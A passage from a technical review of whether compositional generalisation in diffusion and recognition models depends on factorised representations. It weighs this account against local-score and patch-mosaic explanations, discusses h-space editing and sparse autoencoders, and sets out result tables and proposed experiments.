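Both replies are reasonable and weaken the case based on correlations, but they don't show that a factorised layer is sufficient. The 2021 and 2025 decoders each received perfectly separate factors at a known layer for every combination, and both still failed, so a better score for that layer could not have predicted success.

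Other studies did find a benefit from separating factors. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) trained models on data in which object colour and shape were linked, then tested them on new combinations. The baseline models often reconstructed the shape that had gone with that colour in training, while models with disentangled factors generalised better. Separating factors can therefore remove one source of error, misleading associations in the training data.

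*Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) improved disentanglement and generalisation to missing regions by changing the decoder. The decoder copies the latent vector to every position in the image, appends that position's coordinates, and applies the same convolutional network everywhere. It can therefore learn one rule for comparing the object's position with a pixel's position, and reuse it where no training object appeared. The better generalisation may be due as much to this shared rule as to the more disentangled code.

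Montero and colleagues confirmed part of this result, finding that the same decoder design helped with position alone but not with shape and position together. Their encoder correctly represented circles in the middle of the canvas even though training had excluded them. But when they used triangles and squares and withheld only the squares from the middle, the encoder misplaced those squares and the reconstructions failed.

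Outside image generation, *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) studied networks that invent a code of discrete symbols to communicate. When each position in a message referred to a single property of the input, the code was very likely to generalise to new combinations of properties. But according to Montero and colleagues' account of that work, entangled codes also generalised when the training data were rich enough.

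## Whether composition needs factorised structure, and rival explanations

The claim that composition depends on factorised representations can mean three things. Factorisation might be necessary, meaning that a model cannot compose without it. The degree of factorisation might predict composition, meaning that models with more factorised representations compose better. Or factorisation might cause composition, meaning that making a model's representation more factorised would make the model compose.

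These claims need different evidence. A proof can show that composition needs factorisation in models that meet its assumptions, and a comparison of many models can show that factorisation predicts composition. Showing that factorisation causes composition requires an experiment that changes the factorisation and little else. None of these claims implies that factorisation is sufficient, and the decoder that failed with perfectly separate inputs is evidence that it isn't.

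### A proof for recognition models

Uselis and colleagues make the case for necessity. They study recognition, in which a fixed encoder turns an image into a vector and a linear readout names the value of each factor. They ask what the vectors must look like if a readout trained on some combinations is to work on all of them, and they set three requirements:

- *Divisibility:* for every combination of values, the readout assigns some region of the vector space to that combination.
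- *Transferability:* a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations classifies all combinations correctly.
- *Stability:* readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

Transferability implies divisibility, so the last two requirements do most of the work.

The theorem covers k factors with two values each, and a readout trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The permitted training sets can be all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. They can also be much smaller sets, each containing one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. If the three requirements hold, the vectors must have the additive form, and the steps for different factors must be perpendicular.

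As a simple example, suppose x is 10 or 16 and y is 5 or 20. The four combinations of these two factors are the corners of a figure in the vector space, and both rules allow any three corners as a training set.

1. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Only the training examples closest to that boundary determine its position.
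2. If (16, 20) is missing, (16, 5) is the only example with x = 16, so it must be one of the closest. Leaving out the other corners in turn puts each corner in this position. Stability requires the same boundary every time, so all four corners are equally far from it.
3. Changing y therefore moves the vector parallel to the boundary for x, and changing x moves it parallel to the boundary for y.
4. The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. Applying this to every set of three corners makes opposite sides of the figure parallel and adjacent sides perpendicular, so the figure is a rectangle.

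A rectangle is the additive form with perpendicular parts. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that any representation of this kind composes under the same assumptions.

Stability is the most demanding assumption. Suppose a square has corners at (±1, ±1), and a third coordinate, h times the product of the other two, bends it out of its plane. The interaction share is then h²/(2 + h²). A widest-margin readout trained on any three corners still classifies the fourth correctly as long as h² is below ½, which means an interaction share below 20%. Below that limit, the bent square composes without being additive, and only the stability requirement excludes it. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice.

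The theorem also does not restrict how the values of one factor relate to each other. Ordered and category-like codes can both satisfy it, so it supports factorisation but not continuity.

A representation needs at least k dimensions for linear readouts to classify every value of k factors, however many values each factor has. Two ramps are therefore enough for all 1,024 blob positions. The minimum rises to 1 + k(n − 1) if each factor has n values and the readout can give only two scores, one for the correct value and one shared by all the wrong values. For the blob grid that is 63 dimensions, about the size of a code with separate one-hot units for x and y. When Uselis and colleagues trained encoders from scratch, those trained with ordinary cross-entropy came closest to k dimensions, while those trained with a binary version of the loss typically needed about 2k.

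### The correlation across encoders

Uselis and colleagues tested whether factorisation predicts composition by comparing CLIP models, the similar SigLIP models, and DINO models, which learn from images alone. On three image datasets with known factors, encoders with a higher additive share R² allowed more accurate recognition of unseen combinations. A CLIP network with random weights had low R² and low accuracy. The relationship held when the researchers changed the fraction of combinations used for training, and when they replaced trained readouts with text descriptions of each value.

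This is good evidence that the two measurements are correlated in recognition models, but both depend on the same linear probes. R² covers only the directions that the probes use, and the accuracy score comes from the probes themselves. An encoder that makes the factors hard to read could therefore score poorly on both for that reason alone. A generally better encoder could also score higher on both, even if factorisation is not the cause.

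A causal test would have to change the additive structure while keeping the information in the representation the same. Uselis and colleagues did not do this. Farid and colleagues added a continuous target to MaskGIT, which separated its colour and shape neurons and improved composition. But the target also changed what the whole network learned, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of factorisation either.

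These results extend to diffusion models only by inference, because the theorem concerns reading factor values from an image's vector, whereas a diffusion model receives the values and produces an image. If earlier nonlinear layers count as part of the encoder, the theorem applies to the representation just before a final linear readout. A blob picture is not additive, so in a blob model the theorem could describe only an intermediate layer. The proof does not show which layer that would be, or that a generator needs such a layer at all.

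### Local scores

The main rival explanation, which Arwen Bradley develops in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, concerns which parts of the input affect each part of the output. It is based on the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image with respect to its pixels. The score gives the direction to change each pixel to make the image more probable. A network that estimates noise also estimates the score, because the score is the expected noise divided by −√(1 − ᾱ_t).

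In general, the score at one pixel can depend on every other pixel and on the whole request. A *local conditional score* depends only on a subset N of the pixels and a subset L of the request:

score at pixel i = ∂/∂x_i log p(x_N | c_L)

In a scene with several objects, N might contain the pixels near pixel i, and L might contain only the label of the nearest object. The subsets can change with the noise level. They don't have to be close together in the image, because "local" here means that the score has few dependencies.

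Bradley connects this property to a definition of composition from earlier work by Bradley et al. (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*. In the version for a single model, each condition c_j controls its own set of pixels M_j, and the sets do not overlap. The distribution of images is then a product:

p(x | c) = p · p(x_M₁ | c₁) · p(x_M₂ | c₂) · …

Bradley proves that a distribution has this form exactly when its score is local in the corresponding way. The noise is independent at every pixel, so adding it preserves the product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to a pixel in M₁ leaves only the first term. Conversely, if the score at a pixel in M₁ doesn't depend on pixels in M₂, the mixed second derivatives of the log-probability are zero, so the log-probability is a sum and the distribution is a product.

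Real scenes split into independent objects only approximately, because objects cast shadows and hide each other. Bradley shows that the local score is then approximately right, and that its error shrinks as noise increases. A model could therefore place the objects independently while the noise is heavy and add their shadows later.

The pixel version of the theory can explain how a model adds objects in separate places, but not how it combines the x and y of one blob, since both affect the same pixels. Crossing stripes also share pixels, but rotating the axes of pixel space separates their x and y. On wrapped images, one set of the new coordinates describes differences between columns and depends only on x, and another describes differences between rows and depends only on y. The noise remains independent in these coordinates, so the score is local in them. No rotation separates x and y for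 blobs, because rotation leaves their 73% interaction share unchanged. The local account therefore also predicts that stripes are easier to compose than blobs.

### Drawing more objects than in training

Bradley tested the theory on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects. The models had to draw an object at each location they were given. The training images contained at most one, three or five objects, with 500,000 images for each number of objects. Requests for more objects were out of distribution.

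The first three models in the table used the same U-Net design and images, but received the locations in different forms. One received a 16 × 16 grid marking every object. Another received the same kind of grid marking only one randomly chosen object. The third received a list of coordinates in randomly chosen slots. Bradley counted the objects with an automatic classifier and reported the largest number that each model could usually draw.

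| Request | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1 to 3 | Trained on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, all objects marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of all objects | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, locality enforced | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List, locality enforced | not tested | 9 | not tested |

The grid and the list contain nearly the same information, so the difference between 7 and 3 is another example of how much the conditioning code matters.

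To measure locality, Bradley removed one location from the request at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed at each location. Under heavy noise, the successful grid model responded at each location mainly to the label for that location, while the two weaker models did not. The model with only one object marked still relied mostly on nearby *pixels*, so pixel locality alone was not enough. Across seven models, each examined at three stages of training, more local responses to the request correlated with a greater ability to draw extra objects.

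Bradley then enforced locality directly. The modified network denoised overlapping patches of the image, and each patch received only its own position and the location labels inside it. The program then assembled the central parts of the denoised patches into an image. The model, which had struggled to draw more than two objects, could now draw nine. With patches as large as the image, it failed again, so another feature of the new design is unlikely to explain the improvement.

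This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations considered here, although the numbers in the table are generous because they allow some failures and the classifier counts extra objects as well as requested ones. When the local grid model received nine locations, 34% of its images had exactly nine objects and 31% had ten. For the local list model, only 43% of images had nine or more, below the 50% that Bradley's definition of success requires. Both models still did far better than the unmodified ones.

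The intervention also makes the task easier by design. A scene with nine objects is unfamiliar as a whole, but most of its patches contain no more objects than patches from training. The experiment therefore shows that locality is enough when the task is local, but not that a model needs locality to compose colour with shape.

### Where the two accounts meet

When conditions affect the same pixels, Bradley proposes that the score may be local in *feature space*. An invertible transformation would turn the image into separate groups of features, such as one for style and one for content. Bradley describes this as a form of disentanglement with orthogonal subspaces, which is close to the additive form in the theorem of Uselis and colleagues.

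The two accounts still differ, because only a local score in feature space limits what later layers do with the parts of a factorised layer. It requires the update to the style features to depend only on the style request and other style features. This extra condition would exclude networks that have a factorised layer but fail to use it.

The condition is hard to meet. Unless the transformation is a rotation, noise that is independent at every pixel generally stops being independent in feature space. The network would have to learn a different transformation for each noise level, and Bradley leaves open how feasible this is. Taking logarithms separates x from y in a clean image of the blob, but not once noise is present.

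The evidence is much weaker for feature space than for locations. In one test, Bradley trained a CLEVR model to draw objects in requested colours. After training on one to five objects, it could sometimes draw seven, but the criterion was looser, and only 16 of 64 images met the request for seven.

Bradley also tested SDXL for a necessary sign of local scores in feature space. In theory, conditions that control separate features should shift the activations in perpendicular directions, giving a similarity of zero. Prompts from different categories, such as animals and art styles, produced shifts with an average similarity of 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 within a category.

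Bradley measured every shift from the response to a blank prompt, so some of the remaining similarity could come from a response shared by all non-empty prompts. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network and 1.42 in the pixels, so the categories were at best modestly better separated inside the network than in the pixels.

### New images from familiar patches

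Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain some new images without referring to factors. They ask how diffusion models can produce new images when a network that learned the exact score for a finite training set could only reproduce its training images. At each step, the exact score pulls the noisy picture towards every training image, weighted by the probability that the picture is a noised version of that image. As the picture gets closer to one image, that image's weight grows and its pull strengthens, until the picture becomes a copy of it.

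Convolutional networks can't compute this exact score, for two reasons. Each output pixel depends mostly on a limited neighbourhood, and the network applies the same operation at every position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible score under these constraints:

| Constraint | What the model can generate |
|---|---|
| None | copies of training images |
| Same operation everywhere | shifted copies of training images |
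| Local neighbourhoods | patches from different images, each in its original position |
| Both | patches from different images, in any position |

When a model uses only local neighbourhoods, it compares distant pixels with the training data separately, so they can match different images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

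Their simplest example has a training set of one black image and one white image, with neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels. A picture is allowed if each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. A black line two pixels wide on a white background is allowed, because each black pixel has six black pixels in its neighbourhood, including itself. In a line one pixel wide, each black pixel has only three, so the line is not allowed. The number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

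The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks without attention, after matching the neighbourhood size to the network at each noise level. On four standard image sets, the median r² between the formula's picture and the network's ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the data and the architecture. The formula also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs. The neighbourhoods shrink to less than about five pixels late in the process, so a leg can start to form in one part of the picture without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

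For a U-Net with attention, which is not local, the median r² fell to 0.77. The exact score, which only copies training images, reached 0.48 on the same pictures. Attention often turned the mosaic into a more coherent object, which the theory doesn't explain. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba et al., 2025) independently found that combining local denoisers produces images similar to those of trained networks.

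Kamb and Ganguli attribute the locality to the architecture, while Lukoianov and colleagues, whose work Bradley discusses, argue that it comes from the statistics of the images. Bradley's account holds under either explanation.

These results show that a network can produce a new arrangement of parts without an abstract variable for each part. They don't explain how a model follows a request, because the mosaic theory describes generation without a request. If every blob in a large square is missing from training, a network that can move patches could still draw a blob there using patches from elsewhere. But the theory doesn't explain what would make it draw the blob at (16, 20) in particular. A network that has to keep patches in their original positions must leave the middle of the square white, as it was in training.

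### When the target lies outside the training data

The local account relies on accurate scores. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied what happens when a network has to estimate scores in regions where it had little training data. They considered a base distribution P₀, such as empty rooms, and two variations P₁ and P₂, such as rooms with a couch and rooms with a painting. The target combines both changes:

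P(x) ∝ P₁(x) · P₂(x) / P₀(x)

The corresponding score is s₁ + s₂ − s₀, so a program can try to generate the combination by applying this formula to the network's three estimates at each denoising step. This can go wrong because the estimates are inaccurate, or because the formula can stop holding once noise is added, even if the estimates are exact. *Feynman-Kac correction* addresses the second problem by generating many candidates together, giving each a weight, and repeatedly copying those with high weights.

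The clearest test used points in a plane. In one case, the base had a variance of 1 in both directions, and each variation raised the variance to 10 in a different direction, so the target had a variance of 10 in both. The problem was perfectly factorised because each variation affected its own coordinate, but training data were scarce where both coordinates were large. Soiffer and colleagues compared this case with one where the data covered the target, and with versions that did not factorise.

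The table gives the sliced Wasserstein-2 distance between generated samples and the target (lower is better) for networks trained on 10,000 examples and for the exact scores.

| Problem | Learned scores | Learned, corrected with 256 candidates | Exact scores | Exact, corrected with 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, target covered | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Not factorised, target covered | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
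| Factorised, target not covered | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| Not factorised, target not covered | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

Correction works as intended with exact scores, but it makes the result much worse when the scores are learned and the target is uncovered, because the weights then reflect the network's errors and the program keeps copying the wrong candidates. In the factorised case, the corrected samples were further from the target than samples straight from the base distribution, which would have a distance of 2.16 and include neither requested change.

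Plain addition did better than the paper's title suggests. The uncovered target is more than three times as wide as the covered one, which raises the distance even for exact scores. Learned scores were 2.1 times as far from the target as exact scores in the covered factorised case and 3.5 times as far in the uncovered one. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 also reduced the uncovered distance from 0.966 to 0.395.

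Soiffer and colleagues repeated the test on generated pictures of rooms. When the data covered the target, the models mostly combined a couch with a painting, and correction helped them combine a couch with a coffee table, which competes with the couch for floor space. When the combination was rare in training, couches and paintings sometimes appeared together, but couches and coffee tables never did, and the pictures were often badly warped. Even then, the combination made up about 1.7% of the training images for each condition. The main results are sample pictures without success rates.

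The paper conjectures that no procedure applied during generation can reliably solve such problems for "vanilla" models, meaning those trained only to estimate scores with standard methods. The experiments make this plausible for combinations produced by adding scores. They don't show that a single model given both conditions together, as the blob and CLEVR models were, must fail.

In the factorised case, locality might remove the difficulty. Large values of each coordinate were common in training, and only the combination was rare. A network that estimated each coordinate's score from that coordinate alone would therefore only receive familiar inputs. Standard networks can use both coordinates for each estimate, so they can go wrong when the pair is unfamiliar. Bradley's standard and local models differ in the same way, but Soiffer and colleagues did not test a local network.

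### What would separate the explanations

The accounts make different predictions for the tasks discussed so far. The row on scarce training data extends the findings of Soiffer and colleagues to single requests, which they did not test.

| Account | Unseen position | Unseen pair of attributes | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised representation | works for new pairings of familiar x and y; a new x also needs a continuous code | works if later layers combine the parts consistently | works if each location counts as a separate factor |
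| Local conditional scores | works if the network applies one rule at every location | works only if the score is local in some feature space | works if each object depends on its own label |
| Patch mosaics | possible if patches can move, but without control over the position | possible if training contains all the necessary patches | possible, but without control over the number |
| Scarce training data | gets worse further from the data | gets worse as the pair becomes rarer | gets worse as scenes become less familiar |

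Scenes with extra objects are a poor way to distinguish the first two accounts. On a location grid, each cell is a factor with two values, empty or occupied, so a scene with nine objects is also an unseen combination of familiar factor values. Unseen pairs of attributes on a single object are a better test, because pixel locality can't separate two properties that affect the same pixels.

A suitable experiment would train models on scenes with one to three objects, each with a requested location, colour and shape, and withhold some pairs of colour and shape. One model would be standard, a second would enforce locality as Bradley did, and a third would penalise the interaction between colour and shape at a chosen layer. If factorisation causes composition of attributes, the third model should do better on the withheld pairs, even if it can't draw more than three objects. If pixel locality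 matters instead, the second should be better at drawing more than three objects but have little advantage on withheld pairs within a single object.

Another test would take less compute because it needs no new training. Suppose a model has seen red circles, red triangles and blue circles, but fails to draw blue triangles. The additive form predicts that the activation vector for a blue triangle equals the vector for a red triangle, plus that for a blue circle, minus that for a red circle. An experimenter could insert this vector at one layer while the model generates the image, using the same noise throughout. If blue triangles then appeared, the failure would come from coupling at or before that layer, and removing that coupling would have made the model compose. If they did not, the cause would more likely be in the later layers, or in information that bypasses the chosen layer through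 skip connections.

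## What is known about diffusion models of natural images

Researchers cannot compute a layer's interaction share from photographs, because a collection of photographs does not cover every combination of factor values. They also cannot, in general, identify the factors from images alone, according to Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result. Studies of large diffusion models therefore use less direct evidence, such as vectors that change a picture when added to the activations.

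Most results for natural images establish only *editability*, meaning that a vector has a recognisable effect, such as adding a smile. Editability does not imply that the representation is continuous or factorised.

### Editing the bottleneck

Kwon and colleagues (2022) started much of this work by editing the activations at the narrow middle of a U-Net, which they called *h-space*. It is the layer that Liang and colleagues avoided in the blob models. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the procedure. A deterministic sampler first runs backwards from a real photograph to the noise that would produce it. The program then regenerates the photograph from that noise, adding a vector Δh_t to the bottleneck activations h_t at each step:

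x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + D_t(h_t)

Here P_t is the network's current estimate of the clean picture, and D_t is the term that puts some of the estimated noise back. The edit changes only P_t. A change in the noise estimate moves the two terms in opposite directions, so if the edit changed both, its effects would largely cancel. Halfway through a 50-step sampler on Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, editing P_t alone changes the next picture about ten times as much as making the same edit in both terms. A successful edit therefore does not show what the network would produce if its activations changed in that way during normal sampling.

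*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) demonstrates vector arithmetic in h-space by adding a difference vector that makes a face smile. It also notes that h-space doesn't completely determine the image. Later papers often make stronger claims about the space. *FLUID* (2025), a method for disguising faces, says that h-space "exhibits linearity and disentanglement". The smile example shows that h-space can be edited. If the same vector worked equally well on many different faces, that would be evidence of an aligned code, but it would still not show that the rest of the code stayed the same.

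*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) questions the linearity, arguing that adding a vector ignores the geometry of the bottleneck. If the activations have similar lengths, they lie near a sphere, and a straight line between two of them cuts through its inside. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.71. *GeoNaviDiff* moves along the surface instead. Such a path can be continuous, but its direction changes, so the code is not aligned.

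*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that paintings by different artists form well-separated clusters in h-space at several noise levels. This separation does not show that style is independent of content, or how the space between two styles is organised.

### Smooth paths between pictures

*Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) built a smoother code into the model instead of looking for one in an existing network. An encoder that summarises an image in 512 numbers, z, was trained together with a diffusion model conditioned on z. The starting noise, x_T, is a second code that holds whatever z leaves out. Changing x_T while keeping z fixed altered only minor details, such as hair and skin texture.

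To morph one photograph into another, they moved z along a straight line:

z(λ) = (1 − λ) · z₁ + λ · z₂

The starting noise moved along an arc at the same time. Head pose, background and facial attributes changed gradually, but interpolating only the starting noise of an ordinary diffusion model gave abrupt transitions.

This is evidence of continuity for whole images, mainly because the intermediate pictures still looked like faces. The gradual change alone is weaker evidence, because a small change in a network's input usually makes a small change in its output. Many properties changed together along each path, so the result is weak evidence about how any one of them is encoded. Also, z is a learned conditioning code, so the hidden activations of the denoising network may be organised differently.

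In text-to-image models, a straight path between text conditions may not produce a straight path between images. *ELROND* (2026) generated 700 image sequences by interpolating linearly between text conditions for different concepts, then embedded the images in CLIP's image space. Their root-mean-square deviation from a straight line was 0.43, where a straight path would give zero. This is evidence against alignment, but not against continuity. The deviation also depends on the space in which it is measured, and *ELROND* points out that steps of equal size for the diffusion model can be unequal in CLIP's space.

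### What an edit or a linear probe leaves open

**Unknown factors.** Researchers can check only the properties that somebody has thought to measure. An edit that adds a smile and preserves ten other attributes may still change an eleventh. "Smile" may also combine several factors, such as the shape of the mouth and the narrowing of the eyes. Methods that find directions without labels have a related difficulty, since they depend on manual inspection to give each direction a meaning (*SCALEX*, 2025).

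**Correlated attributes.** Suppose a layer has a perfectly factorised code for faces, in which smiling adds a vector a and being a woman adds a vector b. The usual way to find a smile direction is to subtract the average activation for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones. If women make up 60% of the smiling faces in the collection and 40% of the others, the result is

a + (0.6 − 0.4) · b = a + 0.2b

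Adding this vector would make a face smile and look slightly more feminine, even though the layer represents the two factors separately. An edit that changes both factors therefore does not prove that the layer couples them.

A clean edit does not prove that a representation is factorised, because a coupled representation could also allow one. For example, smiling might add one vector for women and a perpendicular vector of equal length for men. The average of the two vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so adding it could make both groups smile.

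Linear probes have the same problem. If two attributes agree in 90% of the images, a probe that detects only one of them predicts the other with 90% accuracy. Testing the probe on the 10% of images where the attributes disagree would show that it detects only one.

**Directions that work only near one image.** Any smooth code looks additive over short distances. Let f(x, y) be the activations for two factors. Changing x by p and y by q produces an interaction of

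f(x + p, y + q) − f(x + p, y) − f(x, y + q) + f(x, y)

For small changes, the interaction is approximately p · q times the mixed second derivative of f. Halving both edits halves the effect of each but reduces the interaction to a quarter, so sufficiently small edits combine well even in a coupled code. Park and colleagues (2023) used this kind of local geometry to find the directions that matter most around each picture, by taking the derivative of the bottleneck activations with respect to the noisy picture. A direction that gives a good edit around one picture may not be the right direction for another.

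The formula also allows a better test. A researcher cannot list every factor of a photograph, but can prompt the model for all combinations of a few chosen properties, such as smiling and unsmiling faces of men and women. Averaging the activations for each combination over many starting noises would fill a 2 × 2 grid, and the formula applied to that grid should give zero if the code is additive. This would measure how the model combines the chosen words, without assuming that they are the true factors of the images. Bradley's measurements on SDXL are similar, but they compare the angles between changes rather than measure the interaction.

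### Sparse autoencoders

Since about 2025, many researchers have switched from searching for one direction at a time to using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model with a U-Net. Their version also tracks when each feature acts during generation:

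1. They generated 50,000 training images and recorded what one cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net added to the activations. They did this at six of the 50 sampling steps, so each position in the image gave a sequence of six vectors.
2. They standardised the vectors and fitted a linear prediction of each vector a_i from the previous one. Subtracting the prediction leaves the new content, r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i).
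3. They joined the first vector and the five remainders into one long vector z and rescaled its parts so that none would dominate.
4. They trained an encoder to turn z into 3,840 feature strengths and a linear decoder to rebuild z from them. On average, only 50 features could be active at once.
5. They converted each feature's decoder direction back into a sequence of activation vectors. This shows when the feature enters the picture, and adding the sequence to the activations can steer the image.

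The second step is included because neighbouring activations are so similar that an autoencoder trained on the raw sequences uses much of its dictionary to represent content carried over from earlier steps. On held-out images, removing the predictable part raised the share of variance explained in the new content from 18% to 31%, but lowered the share explained in the raw activations from 58% to 47%.

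Both versions left a large share of the activations unexplained. That share could be noise, detail that would need more features, or interaction between factors. The figures depend on compressing a whole sequence into about 50 active features, so they don't set an upper limit on how much an additive code could explain. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders accurately reconstructed activations of Flux 1, a much larger model. The autoencoders' features were easier to interpret than single neurons and could be used to steer the images.

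Steering with sparse autoencoder features shows that a representation can be edited, and does so more systematically than steering with hand-picked directions. It does not show that the representation is factorised, because a sparse autoencoder can describe a coupled code perfectly. For example, the layer with one unit for each blob position is thoroughly coupled, yet describing it takes only one active feature at a time. Similarly, a feature for "red cube" in a natural image model might be easy to recognise but still mix colour with shape.

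Sparse features can also make a continuous code look like a set of categories. If a factor's code is a circle and the autoencoder has eight features, each pointing to the middle of a 45° sector, it can reconstruct 95% of the variance with only the best feature active at a time. An observer would find eight separate features, although the circle has no divisions. Gurnee and colleagues found features along curved manifolds in a language model, which shows that this is a practical concern.

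Some recent methods use labels to interpret features. *CASL* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on U-Net activations, then learns a linear map that aligns selected features with concepts chosen by people, and tests those features by intervention. Labels make it clearer what a feature is supposed to mean, but they don't remove correlations between concepts.

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) imposes the separation directly by giving each concept its own block of ten numbers, which stays at zero for prompts without that concept. A linear decoder then rebuilds the prompt's embedding from the blocks. The training set contained about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and some concepts never appeared together in it. Inspection of the output images suggested that the blocks could be combined in new ways. This is evidence that a factorised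 description of the *prompt* can be useful, but the method did not examine the image model's hidden layers. The image model may also have seen the new combinations before, because it had already trained on a vast range of pictures.

### Natural images as separate pieces

A continuous code for each factor is only one possibility. Natural images might instead fall into groups, with smooth variation inside each group and no common scale between them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, study a simple mathematical version. Each class k has its own small subspace with perpendicular axes U_k, and an image from that class is

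x_0 = U_k a + δ · Ũ_k e

The first term is the class-specific content. The second adds weaker variation along the axes of all the other classes, with a and e as standard Gaussian noise. With equally common classes and mutually perpendicular subspaces, the best estimate of the clean image from a noisy one, x_t = x_0 + σ · noise, is

x̂_0 = Σ_l β_l · U_l U_lᵀ x_t, where β_l = ξ + (ζ − ξ) · w_l

Here w_l is the estimated probability that the image belongs to class l, ζ = 1/(1 + σ²) and ξ = δ²/(δ² + σ²). If the class is clear, the denoiser multiplies the class-specific part by ζ and the rest by ξ. With δ = 0.1, those multipliers are 0.99 and 0.50 at σ = 0.1, but 0.92 and 0.10 at σ = 0.3. Under moderate noise, the denoiser therefore removes most of the irrelevant detail but keeps most of the class information. Under very heavy noise, it can no longer identify the class.

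This explains why features from diffusion models are usually most useful for classification at an intermediate noise level. Li and colleagues also found that this peak in usefulness disappears as a model starts to memorise its training data. The result is a reason for caution about the torus experiment, which used activations from the last and least noisy step.

The model resembles the patch code described earlier in that each piece has its own directions, but here the pieces are classes of images rather than stretches of one factor's range. The theory assumes that the subspaces exist, so the peak it predicts is not direct evidence that a trained network contains them. Other accounts could also predict a peak, as long as light noise preserves irrelevant detail and heavy noise destroys relevant detail.

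*DisCo-Diff* (2024) indirectly supports a piecewise view. It gave a diffusion model a few learned discrete variables alongside its continuous noise, and image quality improved. These variables could help by indicating which group an image belongs to, so that the network only has to model the smoother variation that remains. The improvement does not show that an ordinary diffusion model forms such variables internally.

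### Concepts as peaks of probability

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, looked for pieces in the distribution that a trained model has learned. They define a concept as a local peak, or *mode*, in the probability of noisy images. Given one example of an unseen combination, the method adds noise to it and repeatedly moves it in the direction of the score:

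x_t ← x_t + η · s_θ(x_t, t)

At a peak the score is zero, and dividing x_t by √ᾱ_t gives an estimate of a clean image. The program repeats the search from many starting points and noise levels, and fits a Gaussian q_j around each peak. It then selects three peaks that together match the example well and multiplies them:

q(x_0) ∝ q_1(x_0)^{w_1} · q_2(x_0)^{w_2} · q_3(x_0)^{w_3}

The weights w differ from pixel to pixel, so one peak can determine the digit while another determines the background. The product then guides the sampler. In an optional last step, the program fine-tunes the model on 256 of the resulting images using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen network.

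One test used coloured handwritten digits, with 120 combinations of digit, digit colour and background in training and 40 withheld. The other used photographs of faces, with 51 combinations of 14 attributes in training and 23 withheld. The table compares generated images with other real images of the withheld combinations. F1 combines realism with coverage of the variety in the real images. Higher F1 and lower FID are better.

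| Method | Digits: F1 | Digits: FID | Faces: F1 | Faces: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training combination | 6.5% | 194.4 | 1.5% | 199.5 |
| Mixture of the three nearest combinations | 5.3% | 181.0 | 1.0% | 191.9 |
| Small random changes to the example | 0.0% | 254.9 | 20.2% | 147.5 |
| Product of peaks | 63.0% | 102.9 | 15.6% | 140.3 |
| Product of peaks, then LoRA | 76.3% | 84.7 | 24.7% | 160.1 |

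The improvement on digits was large. On faces, the product had a lower F1 than varying the example. LoRA raised the F1 but worsened the FID, so neither version was clearly better.

This also differs from drawing an unseen combination on request, because the method starts with a picture of the answer. Wang and colleagues report that the peaks for digits already have the right digit, digit colour and background, so the search may be recovering the whole combination instead of assembling it from separate concepts. Because the weights work pixel by pixel, the method best suits properties that occupy different pixels, such as a digit and its background. The peaks lie in image space, so we cannot tell from them whether the network's activations are piecewise.

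The training backgrounds were all dark colours, and a small test used values outside the training set. The method reproduced a pink digit on black, but on white its peaks drifted back to the dark training backgrounds and the samples turned into speckled noise. Black is a corner of the colour cube, so no mixture of other colours can produce it. The success on black is therefore better described as a short extrapolation than as an interpolation between the training colours, which is what Wang and colleagues call it.

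### Scenes with several objects

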